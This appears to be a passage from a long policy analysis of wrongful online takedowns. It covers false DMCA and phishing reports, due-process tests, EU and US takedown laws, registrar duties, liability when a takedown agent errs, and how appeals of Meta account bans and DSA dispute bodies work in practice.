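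Google warns on its copyright form that one company paid more than $100,000 in costs and legal fees after it targeted material protected by fair use. But if only one false notice in 10,000 led to a payment of that size, the expected penalty would be $10 per notice, and a sender whom no court can reach would expect to pay nothing. EFF (2020) argues that the DMCA's safeguards have not curbed abuse, and Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) says that section 512(f) has "no real teeth". Google's case supports them. Even with its resources, Google took ten months to win against opponents who never replied, and a small shop could hardly afford to do the same.

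Section 512(f) also covers only copyright notices. A person who falsely reports the potter's shop for phishing is not liable under it, but may be liable under other laws.

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act instead requires the platform to act. If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. It has to consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the sender's notices, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, the sender's intent. This is much cheaper than a lawsuit, and the target does not have to prove anything in court.

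The penalty is also mild, since the sender pays nothing to the target and may be able to return under another name. A single well-prepared false report isn't "frequent", and a back-dated article isn't "manifestly" false. The duty applies only to online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, with exemptions for small ones, so it doesn't cover a registrar that receives a false request for a domain hold.

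### When friction keeps real victims away

Any measure that makes false reports harder to file does the same to true ones. Someone whose former partner has posted intimate photographs may not want to send identity documents to the site that published them. A pensioner who recognises a fake bank page will probably give up if the form takes half an hour. A professional attacker can accept the extra work as part of the job.

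The case for checking reporters' identities depends on the share of reports that are false. Suppose an identity check deters 90% of false reporters and 30% of honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 reports would have been false, the check stops 45 false reports and 285 true ones. It does more good than harm only if the average false report causes over six times as much damage as leaving a real case unreported. If half the reports would have been false, the check stops 450 false reports and 150 true ones, and is much easier to justify.

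The same check can therefore make sense for copyright notices from new accounts but do harm on a form for reporting phishing. Phishing reports also need less protection of this kind, because the intermediary can examine the page. If it can see where the page sends card numbers, it doesn't have to trust an anonymous report that the page steals them. It is much harder to tell from a page who wrote an article first or whether a seller has a licence, so the reporter's identity and evidence matter more in those cases.

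The response to a report should also depend on what the reporter is asking for. A person who reports an intimate photograph of themselves wants one item removed, and others may copy it within the hour. A platform can reasonably hide the photograph first and check the claim afterwards, because a mistake does the uploader very little harm. If a stranger asks a registrar to suspend stallhouse.example, which would take four thousand shops offline, the registrar can reasonably insist on a name and evidence before acting.

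## What the law requires, and who pays for a mistake

Due process means notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker. It developed as a restraint on governments, which can take away people's income, property or liberty. A registrar can also cut off a business's income by suspending its domain, but it is a private company, so constitutional due process rules rarely bind it. The domain's owner has to rely on various statutes and contracts, several of which penalise leaving something online far more than removing it by mistake.

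### How much procedure is fair

The standard American test comes from a dispute about disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency wrote to a recipient named Eldridge that he no longer seemed to be disabled. It gave its reasons, let him respond in writing, and then ended his payments. Eldridge could still get a full hearing, but only afterwards, and a decision would take more than a year. He argued that the hearing had to come first. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, rejected that argument for the Supreme Court and named three factors to weigh:

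- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost largely because a mistake could be repaired by giving him all the missed payments if he won later, and because doctors' written reports are reliable evidence that usually settles whether somebody is disabled.

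Suppose a registrar is about to put stallhouse.example on hold over the potter's delivery form. The private interest is four thousand traders' sales, which nobody will repay if the hold is wrong, so on this factor the traders have a better case than Eldridge did. The risk of error is high if the registrar relies on a report it has not checked. A hearing with witnesses would do little to reduce that risk, because most of what matters is visible on the page, but opening the page and asking Stallhouse about it could reduce it a lot. The competing interest is that of the people who might lose money while the registrar checks.

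The Court didn't turn its factors into a formula, but a rough one shows how they interact. Let e be the amount by which a check reduces the chance of a wrongful removal, L the loss from such a removal, s the cost of the check, and d the harm done while it takes place. The check is worthwhile when

e × L > s + d

If a ten-minute check costs €10 in wages and allows another €50 of fraud, its total cost is €60. Using the earlier invented figures, a hold on Stallhouse's domain costs the traders about €400,000, so the check pays for itself if it prevents one wrongful hold in every 6,700 or so checks. Wrongly removing only the potter's page costs €500, so the check would have to prevent a mistake in 12% of cases to pay for itself.

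The test can fail to protect someone in the potter's position. Powell wrote that procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". If an agent is right 99% of the time, its procedure might pass even if nearly all its mistakes fall on small shops with unusual payment forms. Whether that is fair depends on whether the operator could identify such cases in advance and give them more attention.

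### Acting first and hearing the owner later

A fair procedure doesn't always require a hearing before the action. In December 1986, a grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of an Iowa bank, for making false statements to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month without first giving him a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the suspension in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988).

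The Court reasoned that an important public interest can justify acting before a hearing in urgent cases if there is "substantial assurance that the deprivation is not baseless or unwarranted". The indictment supplied that assurance. The law also guaranteed Mallen a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60 days. To judge whether a delay is too long, the Court looked at the harm it does, the reason for it, and the likelihood that the first decision was mistaken.

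Phishing is at least as urgent a threat as a dishonest banker, so a quick block followed by a quick review could meet the same standard. It is harder to supply assurance that the block is justified, because an agent's confidence score comes from the same system that proposes the block, while a grand jury is separate from the FDIC. A second checker would be closer to an indictment if it examined the page itself and did not just copy the agent's label.

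Ninety days would also be far too long for a shop. An emergency hold can lose its purpose within hours, because it protects nobody once Stallhouse deletes the page. The hold on itch.io began about five days after the reported page was gone. The Court also noted that Mallen's suspension did little further damage to a reputation the indictment had already harmed. But a phishing warning may be the first accusation that a shop's customers see.

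These cases apply to most takedowns only by analogy, because the US Constitution's due process clauses restrain the state, not private companies. In *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020), a conservative media organisation sued over YouTube's restrictions on several dozen of its videos. The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not apply because YouTube, despite its ubiquity, is a private forum. That case was about free speech, but courts draw the same line between state and private action for due process. Constitutional limits can apply if an official orders or coerces the removal. Otherwise, the owner of a suspended domain can use the three factors to argue that a registrar behaved unfairly, but cannot sue the registrar for violating them.

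### Copyright: a right of reply that takes two weeks

US copyright law gives users a formal way to contest a removal. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, a host that removes material after a rights holder's notice must promptly tell the user who uploaded it. If the user sends a counter-notice, the host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the rights holder goes to court in the meantime.

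Ten business days is two weeks. If the rival pottery from the earlier example gains €40 for each day the potter's shop is offline, a false copyright notice earns it at least €560, even if the potter replies within the hour. The waiting period, which gives honest rights holders time to go to court, also applies when the notice is dishonest.

To send a counter-notice, the potter must also give a name, address and telephone number, swear under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, even if they live abroad. Someone who posted a critical article anonymously would have to reveal their identity to the person trying to suppress it.

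The Copyright Office describes an exception to the duty to notify the user: a host can keep its legal protection without giving notice if it removes material because it noticed an apparent infringement itself. The potter could therefore be entitled to notice if a rights holder's agent reports a photograph, but not if the host's own agent finds it.

Following these rules is voluntary for hosts, and the legal protection they get in return recently became less valuable. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox, which had kept serving customers whom music companies repeatedly accused of piracy. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable for its customers' piracy only if it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored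 to it, and that knowing about the piracy is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the takedown rules.

The ruling could help or hurt wrongly targeted users. A host with less to fear from lawsuits can more safely reject weak notices. But it may also stop offering counter-notices, because honouring them mainly protects it from claims by the user, and its terms of service probably limit those claims already. There is little sign so far that hosts are moving away from automated removal. In the second half of 2025, before the ruling, Cloudflare used software for 94% of the copyright reports that led to action on its hosting services (64,161 of 67,941).

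### The Take It Down Act: 48 hours and no reply

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced these duties since 19 May 2026, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

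A request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of the person's good-faith belief that it was published without consent. Unlike a copyright notice, it needs no statement under penalty of perjury. The Act's removal procedure doesn't require the platform to notify the uploader, give reasons or consider a reply. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC tells platforms to give each requester a tracking number and to explain any refusal, but does not mention telling the uploader anything.

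Victims need fast removal, and someone who posted the image out of revenge has no legitimate interest in a hearing. But the same procedure applies when the request is false. An adult performer who published their own photographs could lose part of their income because an ex-partner or competitor claimed to represent them. Platforms may offer an appeal, but the Act doesn't require one.

A mistake could also spread to other platforms. The FTC encourages platforms to use hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise an image, to stop removed material from reappearing. It also suggests sharing the hashes with other platforms through services such as StopNCII.org. This spares victims from reporting the same image repeatedly. But if the original request was false, the shared hash could get the performer's photograph removed elsewhere.

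The Act covers services that mainly host users' content and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email and broadband providers. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether platforms must remove AI-generated fakes. The criminal part of the Act names "digital forgeries" separately, but the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions", so a court could decide that platforms need not remove fakes. The FTC treats fakes as covered, and few platforms will want to challenge that reading.

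### European rules on reasons and automated decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the affected person much more information. Article 16 requires hosts to accept notices about illegal content and to decide on them promptly, diligently, objectively and without arbitrariness. Under Article 17, a host that removes content or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual rule behind it. It must also say whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how the user can contest it.

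The potter would learn from such a statement that a host had removed the delivery form as suspected phishing, that no person had looked at it, and where to object. Hosts of any size must provide one, but the Act's complaint and dispute procedures apply only to online platforms above a certain size.

The statement can arrive at the same time as the removal, so it doesn't give the potter a chance to prevent the removal. A host doesn't have to send one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. If an agent mistakenly links the potter's page to a mass phishing campaign, the host may treat the page as spam and conclude that it owes no explanation, even though the mistaken link is what most needs explaining.

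The larger gap concerns domain holds. Article 17 covers hosts, which store information. The Act's recitals list registrars and registries among "mere conduit" services, which transmit information or help it travel. So Stallhouse might get no reasons under this Act for losing its entire domain, even though the potter would get them for losing one page.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

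Losing a shop that provides most of someone's income would probably count as a significant effect, but losing one page might not. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so the potter may qualify as a sole trader, but Stallhouse does not.

A final human review does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber removed drivers from its app for suspected fraud. A court might reach the same conclusion about an abuse analyst who approves whatever the agent recommends.

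A vendor's verdict could itself count as an automated decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that producing a score was already a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a takedown vendor might be responsible for its "malicious" label if hosts nearly always act on it. No court appears to have applied the ruling to phishing reports.

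A user can invoke the Digital Services Act and the GDPR together. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for Danny Mekić, a user of the social network X whose account had become harder to find after software flagged one of his posts. The court held that X had not given him the explanations that both laws required. He had to sue to get them, and few small traders would do that over a missing page.

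### What registrars owe ICANN, and what they owe the owner

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly when they have "actionable evidence" that a domain is being used for phishing, malware, botnets or similar technical abuse. They must take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse. A trademark or copyright complaint does not trigger this duty, so a reporter may have a reason to describe a disputed fan page as phishing.

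The amendment doesn't require a registrar to warn the owner, give reasons or hear a reply. Registrars must consider collateral damage, but they owe that duty to ICANN, and the contract expressly creates no obligations to domain owners. If a registrar ignored the four thousand shops, Stallhouse could complain to ICANN but could not sue under the agreement. Later policy work, including the August 2026 proposal to make registrars investigate a customer's other domains, has concentrated on finding more abusive domains.

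The wording allows a milder response than a hold. As a registrar, Cloudflare relies on its usual warning pages and suspends a domain only when it cannot show one. In the second half of 2025, it took 3,310 actions against technical abuse on domains it had registered. Most registrars cannot show warning pages because they do not also carry their customers' web traffic.

Trademark disputes over domain names give the owner more protection. Under ICANN's dispute policy, a registrar locks the name so that nobody can transfer it while an outside panel decides, but the website keeps working. The owner can respond before losing anything, and can go to court if the panel rules against them. Cloudflare received 107 requests under this policy in the same six months. A lock would not stop a page from stealing card numbers, which partly justifies treating phishing differently, but the difference is harder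 to justify when the alleged phishing is really a dispute about a logo.

The table compares what each set of rules guarantees to the person whose content or domain is affected. Individual companies may offer more.

| Rules | Notice | Reasons | Reply | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Promptly after removal, if a rights holder complained | No detailed explanation required | Counter-notice | Remove quickly; restore in 10–14 business days unless the rights holder sues |
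| Take It Down Act | None | None | None | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Digital Services Act (hosts) | By the time the restriction starts, with some exceptions | Facts, rule and use of automation | Complaint, on larger platforms | Decide on notices in a "timely" way |
| GDPR, for significant automated decisions | Information about the automated decision-making | Meaningful information about its logic | Human intervention and a chance to contest, in contract and consent cases | Usually one month to answer a request |
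| ICANN's 2024 amendment | None | None | None | Act "promptly" on actionable evidence |

### Where the penalties fall

An intermediary will pay attention to what each kind of mistake costs it.

| Rules | If it fails to remove | If it removes wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Possible damages, though less likely since the Cox ruling | Usually nothing if it honours counter-notices |
| Take It Down Act | Civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation | Nothing, if it acted in good faith on apparent facts |
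| Digital Services Act | Possible liability for the content; fines for mishandling notices | Fines or compensation if it broke the Act's procedures |
| GDPR | Nothing under Article 22 | Fines or compensation if the automated decision was unlawful |
| ICANN's 2024 amendment | Breach proceedings and, in the end, loss of accreditation | Nothing specific |

The Take It Down Act is the most lopsided. Suppose a wrongful removal costs a platform $50 in complaints and lost goodwill. If the platform expected to pay the full penalty for every valid request it missed, then under the earlier threshold formula it would remove an image whenever the request had more than about a 0.1% chance of being valid. If it expected a penalty for only one miss in a hundred, the threshold would still be below 9%. The law firm Latham & Watkins likewise concludes that the Act encourages a "somewhat aggressive approach".

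The immunity applies only if the platform acts in good faith, on facts that make the unlawful publication apparent, so a platform whose software removes all reported images without checking them might not qualify. But an uploader would have to sue to establish that, and would need a legal claim that the platform's terms of service don't rule out.

European law gives more weight to the interests of people whose content is removed. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, for failing to provide a statement of reasons as well as for ignoring a notice. Fines for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. But these rules mostly punish bad procedure, so a host that made an honest mistake and explained it properly may owe the potter nothing for the lost sales.

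### Approval before the action

When a takedown requires approval from a judge or another independent body, the reviewer can catch a mistake before it causes harm. This can work well when the approved action is narrow and has been tested.

In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program that Chinese state-backed hackers used for spying, from about 4,258 computers in the United States. French authorities and the security company Sekoia had gained access to a server that sent the malware its instructions. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command, confirmed that it did not affect the computers' normal functions or collect their contents, and obtained nine warrants to send it.

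The owners had no say beforehand, and many probably did not know their computers were infected. The FBI arranged for internet providers to notify them afterwards. This is an easy case under the Mathews factors, because the owners lost only a spying program and the tests had shown a low risk of damage. A private company that sent the same command to strangers' computers without permission could have broken US hacking law, which is one reason commercial takedown agents ask intermediaries to act.

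Each warrant covered an average of more than 470 computers, so judges can approve a method instead of considering every target separately. That only works if the method does the same thing each time, as the PlugX command did. A judge who approved an agent that chooses its own targets and actions as it runs would know much less about what they were permitting.

Microsoft's 2014 action against No-IP shows what a court order can miss. No-IP gives people a fixed web name for a computer whose numeric address keeps changing, such as one connected to a home security camera. Criminals used some of these names to control malware. Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains, and the judge granted the request without hearing from No-IP.

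Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and let all other traffic through. When it took over the domains on 30 June, its servers could not handle the volume. No-IP said about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers stopped working. Microsoft had identified roughly 18,000 names as malicious, about one in 220. It blamed a technical error and said it had restored service by the next morning, which No-IP disputed. Microsoft returned the domains within days. The companies settled on 9 July, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

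A load test would probably have revealed the problem, but a judge deciding whether Microsoft has a good legal claim has little reason to ask about server capacity. No-IP could have raised the issue, but it says Microsoft never contacted it beforehand. Microsoft kept its plan secret because a warning might reach the criminals. That is a fair concern about malware operators, but No-IP's staff could presumably have kept the secret.

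US courts normally require whoever gets such an order to post a bond, which can compensate a party the order wrongly restrained. No-IP was a party to the case, but its customers were not. Spain's football blocks have a similar weakness, since the court's order names LaLiga and the internet providers but not the shops that go offline during matches.

Legislation that Japan passed in May 2025 allows its police and armed forces to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. They need advance approval from a specialist, independent oversight commission rather than a court. If there is no time, they can act first and notify the commission afterwards. The government planned to have the whole system running by 2027.

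A commission can develop technical knowledge that most judges lack. It could ask what else runs on a server, which matters because attackers often work through hacked computers whose owners are victims too. But cyberattacks move quickly, and if officials use the emergency exception for most of them, the commission will mainly review damage that has already happened.

### American immunity for blocking software

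If a business loses customers to a false warning and sues whoever issued it, Section 230 of the Communications Act can block the suit in the United States. One part protects services that restrict material in good faith because they consider it obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Another part, which has no explicit good-faith requirement, protects companies that give others the technical means to restrict such material.

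Zango, which distributed advertising software, sued the antivirus company Kaspersky for blocking its programs. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit held that Kaspersky was immune under the second part. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that such broad immunity could protect a company that blocked a rival's product out of malice or to gain an advantage.

The same court took up that problem in 2019, in a dispute between two companies that sold security programs. Malwarebytes had started to flag Enigma Software's programs as potentially unwanted, and the court ruled that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor for anticompetitive reasons. In a second appeal in 2023, it held that "potentially unwanted program" was only an opinion, but that calling a rival's program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a factual claim and therefore grounds for a false advertising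 case.

Neither ruling helps the potter much. A security company doesn't compete with a pottery, so it has no anticompetitive motive and may remain immune for a careless mistake. The argument for this immunity is that blocking software has to make millions of quick judgments, and its makers would block far less if every target could sue. But immunity also gives them little legal reason to correct a false label on a small business.

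A takedown vendor may have less protection than a maker of antivirus software. The vendor could be immune when its agent updates a blocklist, which is a technical means of restricting access, but not when the agent emails a registrar that the potter runs a phishing site, because the email is the vendor's own statement to somebody else. A court could treat that statement as ordinary defamation or interference with business. The vendor might then rely on free speech, as Koi has against MeetingTV.

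### When everyone blames someone else

Suppose the postal service's vendor reports the potter's genuine form and the registrar puts stallhouse.example on hold. At least four parties contributed to the loss, and each can argue that it isn't responsible.

| Party | Its likely defence |
|---|---|
| Postal service | It hired a specialist and never saw the report |
| Vendor | It only made a request, and the registrar chose the hold |
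| Registrar | It relied on a credible report, and its contract allows suspensions |
| Registry | It followed the registrar's instruction and has no contract with Stallhouse |

After the itch.io outage, BrandShield and the registrar blamed others in much the same way.

Stallhouse's most direct claim is against the registrar, with which it has a contract. But registrars' terms commonly let them suspend domains at their discretion and limit damages to the fees the customer has paid. If the domain costs €15 a year, Stallhouse might recover €15 for a hold that cost its traders €400,000. ICANN's rules also require domain owners to promise to compensate the registry for claims connected with their registration. Consumer law can override some unfair terms, but it protects businesses less.

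Stallhouse has no contract with the vendor or the postal service, so it would need a claim other than breach of contract. Defamation requires a false statement, and usually some degree of fault. Interference with business generally requires intent. Negligence seems to fit better, but American and English courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses when the two sides had no contract or close relationship.

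Stallhouse could try to hold the postal service responsible for its vendor. That is easier if the postal service controlled how the vendor worked, for instance by writing the rules for what counts as impersonation. A client that left everything to an independent contractor has a better defence, even though it supervised the agent less.

Operators of takedown agents are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling came in a small claim and does not bind other courts, but there is no obvious reason why a takedown agent's operator should be treated more leniently.

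A common approach in the economics of law is to place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Here that may be the registrar, which could have spent €10 checking the domain, or the vendor, which could have sent its report to the host instead. But if the registrar earns €1 a year from each domain and has to pay in full, one mistake would wipe out a year's earnings from 400,000 domains. It might then refuse to suspend any domain without a court order, even those that criminals registered themselves.

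The four thousand traders are in the weakest position. They have no contract with the registrar, the vendor or the postal service, and their contract with Stallhouse probably excludes liability for outages. Each lost about €100, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not lost sales. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

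## How appeals work and what they correct

An appeal is a request to review a takedown and reverse it if it was wrong. It has six parts, and a failure in an early part usually prevents the later ones.

| Part of the appeal | What the affected person needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the action | To find out that something is gone or blocked | Nobody sends a notice, or it goes to a mailbox that the takedown disabled |
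| Knowing the reason | The rule, the item and the evidence | The notice gives only a category, such as "fraud" |
| Reaching a decision-maker | Somebody with the power to reverse the action | A chatbot answers, or each company refers the person to another |
| A fresh look | A review that could come out differently | The same software examines the same evidence |
| Restoration | Everything back, permanently | Nobody carries out the ruling, or the software flags the item again |
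| Repair | Compensation, and an end to the false accusation | Usually nobody offers either |

Suppose Stallhouse removes the potter's delivery form and gives only "phishing" as the reason. The potter doesn't know that the postal logo caused the removal, so the appeal will probably just insist that the shop is honest, which a phisher would also say.

### Meta's account bans

During 2025, tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. The complaints continued in 2026. In March, Meta said AI would make more account decisions and handle more appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed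 a petition for human review of appeals, as Constantin reports.

Most of these users found out about the ban quickly because Meta notified them, but the reason was harder to learn. Meta suspended a 21-year-old Texan, whom the BBC calls Lucia, for just over two weeks under its child exploitation policy without telling her which post had broken it. She could only guess that the software had misjudged a picture of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops.

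Many users then couldn't find a person to talk to. Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of photos and contacts when Meta disabled her accounts, and she reached only chatbots, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, appealed a ban for fraud and deception. A week later she received a reply that read in part: "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney, whose accounts hackers had taken over, sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the New York Times asked Meta about the case, Constantin writes.

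Contacting a journalist was often the most effective way to appeal. Meta restored Lucia's account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case, presumably because the press office got somebody to examine it properly. Reversals like this don't show what share of the bans were wrong, since journalists pick strong cases and Meta may restore some accounts just to avoid bad publicity.

Human review didn't always help. In May 2025, Instagram banned a former London teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, under its child exploitation policy. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and told Ryan he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him too.

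Other restorations didn't last either. Yassmine Boussihmed, who owns a dress shop in the Netherlands, got her accounts back after the BBC contacted Meta, but lost the personal one again five minutes later. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then reinstated it. Meta hasn't explained these repeat bans. They may happen because a successful appeal restores the account without changing what led the software to flag it.

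Nobody in these reports describes receiving compensation. Boussihmed lost clients while her shop's account was down. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost access to his patient support groups for 12 days. Ryan feared that the police would come to his door. A user who gets an email saying "We're sorry we've got this wrong" can't learn from it whether anybody else received the accusation.

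In 2025 Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. In 2026 it told the New York Times that its newer AI tools have a lower error rate and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed, and a company that replaces a faulty tool still has to find and reverse the mistakes that tool made.

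### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, published its first ruling on a permanent account ban on 4 June 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld Meta's removal of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it.

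The ban was right, but it came late. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and it missed them on the first of two internal reviews. So the target of a real threat, much like the wrongly banned users, could get a decision only through personal contacts.

More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments that met its terms. Many said Meta had banned them over child exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others said they lost their accounts after hackers misused them. Some paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to support staff, and still got no useful help. Many described appeals that Meta denied within moments. The Board calls this evidence anecdotal, and people with a grievance are much more likely to comment than people without one. But so many similar complaints are a good reason to check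 how the appeals work.

The Board also found that Meta's published rules contradict each other on whether a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes or after ten. On Instagram, there is almost nothing between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta's main intermediate penalty is to block the user from livestreaming, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. The Board suggests making the account read-only for a set period instead. This would also reduce the harm from mistakes, because a wrongly punished shop would keep its followers and old posts while it appealed.

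On appeals, the Oversight Board sets out these principles:

- Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision is wrong.
- They should still be able to see the reasons and use the appeal system after losing the account.
- Meta should tell them what part automation played.
- An appeal should not run the same decision through the same automated process.
- Human review should have priority in borderline cases, especially where one violation leads to a permanent ban.

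The Oversight Board's suggestions to Meta on account bans are not formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* notes that it is unclear whether Meta will change anything substantial. The Board plans to make formal recommendations in later account cases, but its current charter doesn't let it accept appeals from banned users themselves.

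The Board also wants Meta to publish how many accounts it disables and under which rules. Its list doesn't include the number of appeals or how many succeed, so even if Meta published everything on it, outsiders still wouldn't know whether the appeals work.

### What EU law adds

In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, about a removal or suspension. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too. The platform must handle complaints promptly and without arbitrariness, and reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not fully automate. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt.

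If Meta rejected a European user's complaint within seconds, it would be hard to argue that qualified staff had meaningfully supervised the decision. Hanson's rejection took a week, so we can't tell from the timing whether a person was involved. Article 20 also requires the platform to mention outside dispute settlement when it answers a complaint. Constantin quotes part of Meta's reply to Hanson, which doesn't mention it, although Meta may have done so elsewhere.

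Platforms reverse many of the decisions that users appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems and that the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%).

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an outside body, whether or not they have complained to the platform first. *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) explains that a national regulator certifies these bodies, which must be "impartial and independent" and free or nearly free for users. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide. Platforms pay most of the costs and must engage in good faith, but they don't have to follow the decision. Users can still go to court.

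Hughes runs one of the largest such bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and accepted about 12,400, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It asks the platform for the disputed material and compares it with the platform's rules. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may rule in the user's favour by default, without seeing the material.

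| Type of dispute | Decisions | Decisions after reviewing the material | Share of reviewed cases overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform left reported content up | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% |

The remaining 7,378 decisions were defaults, which don't show whether the platform made a mistake, so counting them as ordinary wins would wrongly suggest that users were right 88% of the time. Even the 59% is misleading as a measure of wrongful takedowns, because most of the reviewed cases concerned content that the platform had left up. The 35% is the relevant figure for banned users, but it comes from a very small and possibly unusual set of cases. Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible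 account disputes, or about 2%, and it may have found some kinds of cases easier to locate than others.

In disputes over fraud and scams, Appeals Centre Europe found errors in both directions, overturning 19 of 33 removals and 36 of 45 decisions to leave content up. A platform that removed less content to avoid wrongful removals could leave more scams up.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has a similar gap between defaults and reviewed cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in only 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are useful, but they are open about how often platforms ignore them. In User Rights' cases, TikTok's final handling of the content matched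 the body's conclusion almost 90% of the time. For Meta's platforms the share was around 13%, and complainants got what they wanted in fewer than 7% of cases.

A decision can also arrive too late to matter. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to reach one. A Czech photographer filed a dispute in December 2025 over an artistic nude that Facebook had removed even though it followed Meta's rules on blurring. Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

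Many people with strong cases can't use these bodies. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation or copyright. That rules out appeals against many of the worst accusations in the Meta cases, and appeals by honest resellers whom an agent has mistaken for impersonators.

### Content ID, where the accuser answers first

On YouTube, the party that made a copyright claim also makes the first decision on an appeal against it. Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files from approved rights holders. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track it or take its advertising income. Rights holders chose to take the income for over 90% of claims in 2025, so most claims aren't takedowns.

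YouTube's copyright transparency report describes how uploaders can contest a claim or removal. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate a disputed claim, which lapses if they don't respond. If the dispute fails, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal copyright removal request. After a removal, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the video returns unless the claimant goes to court.

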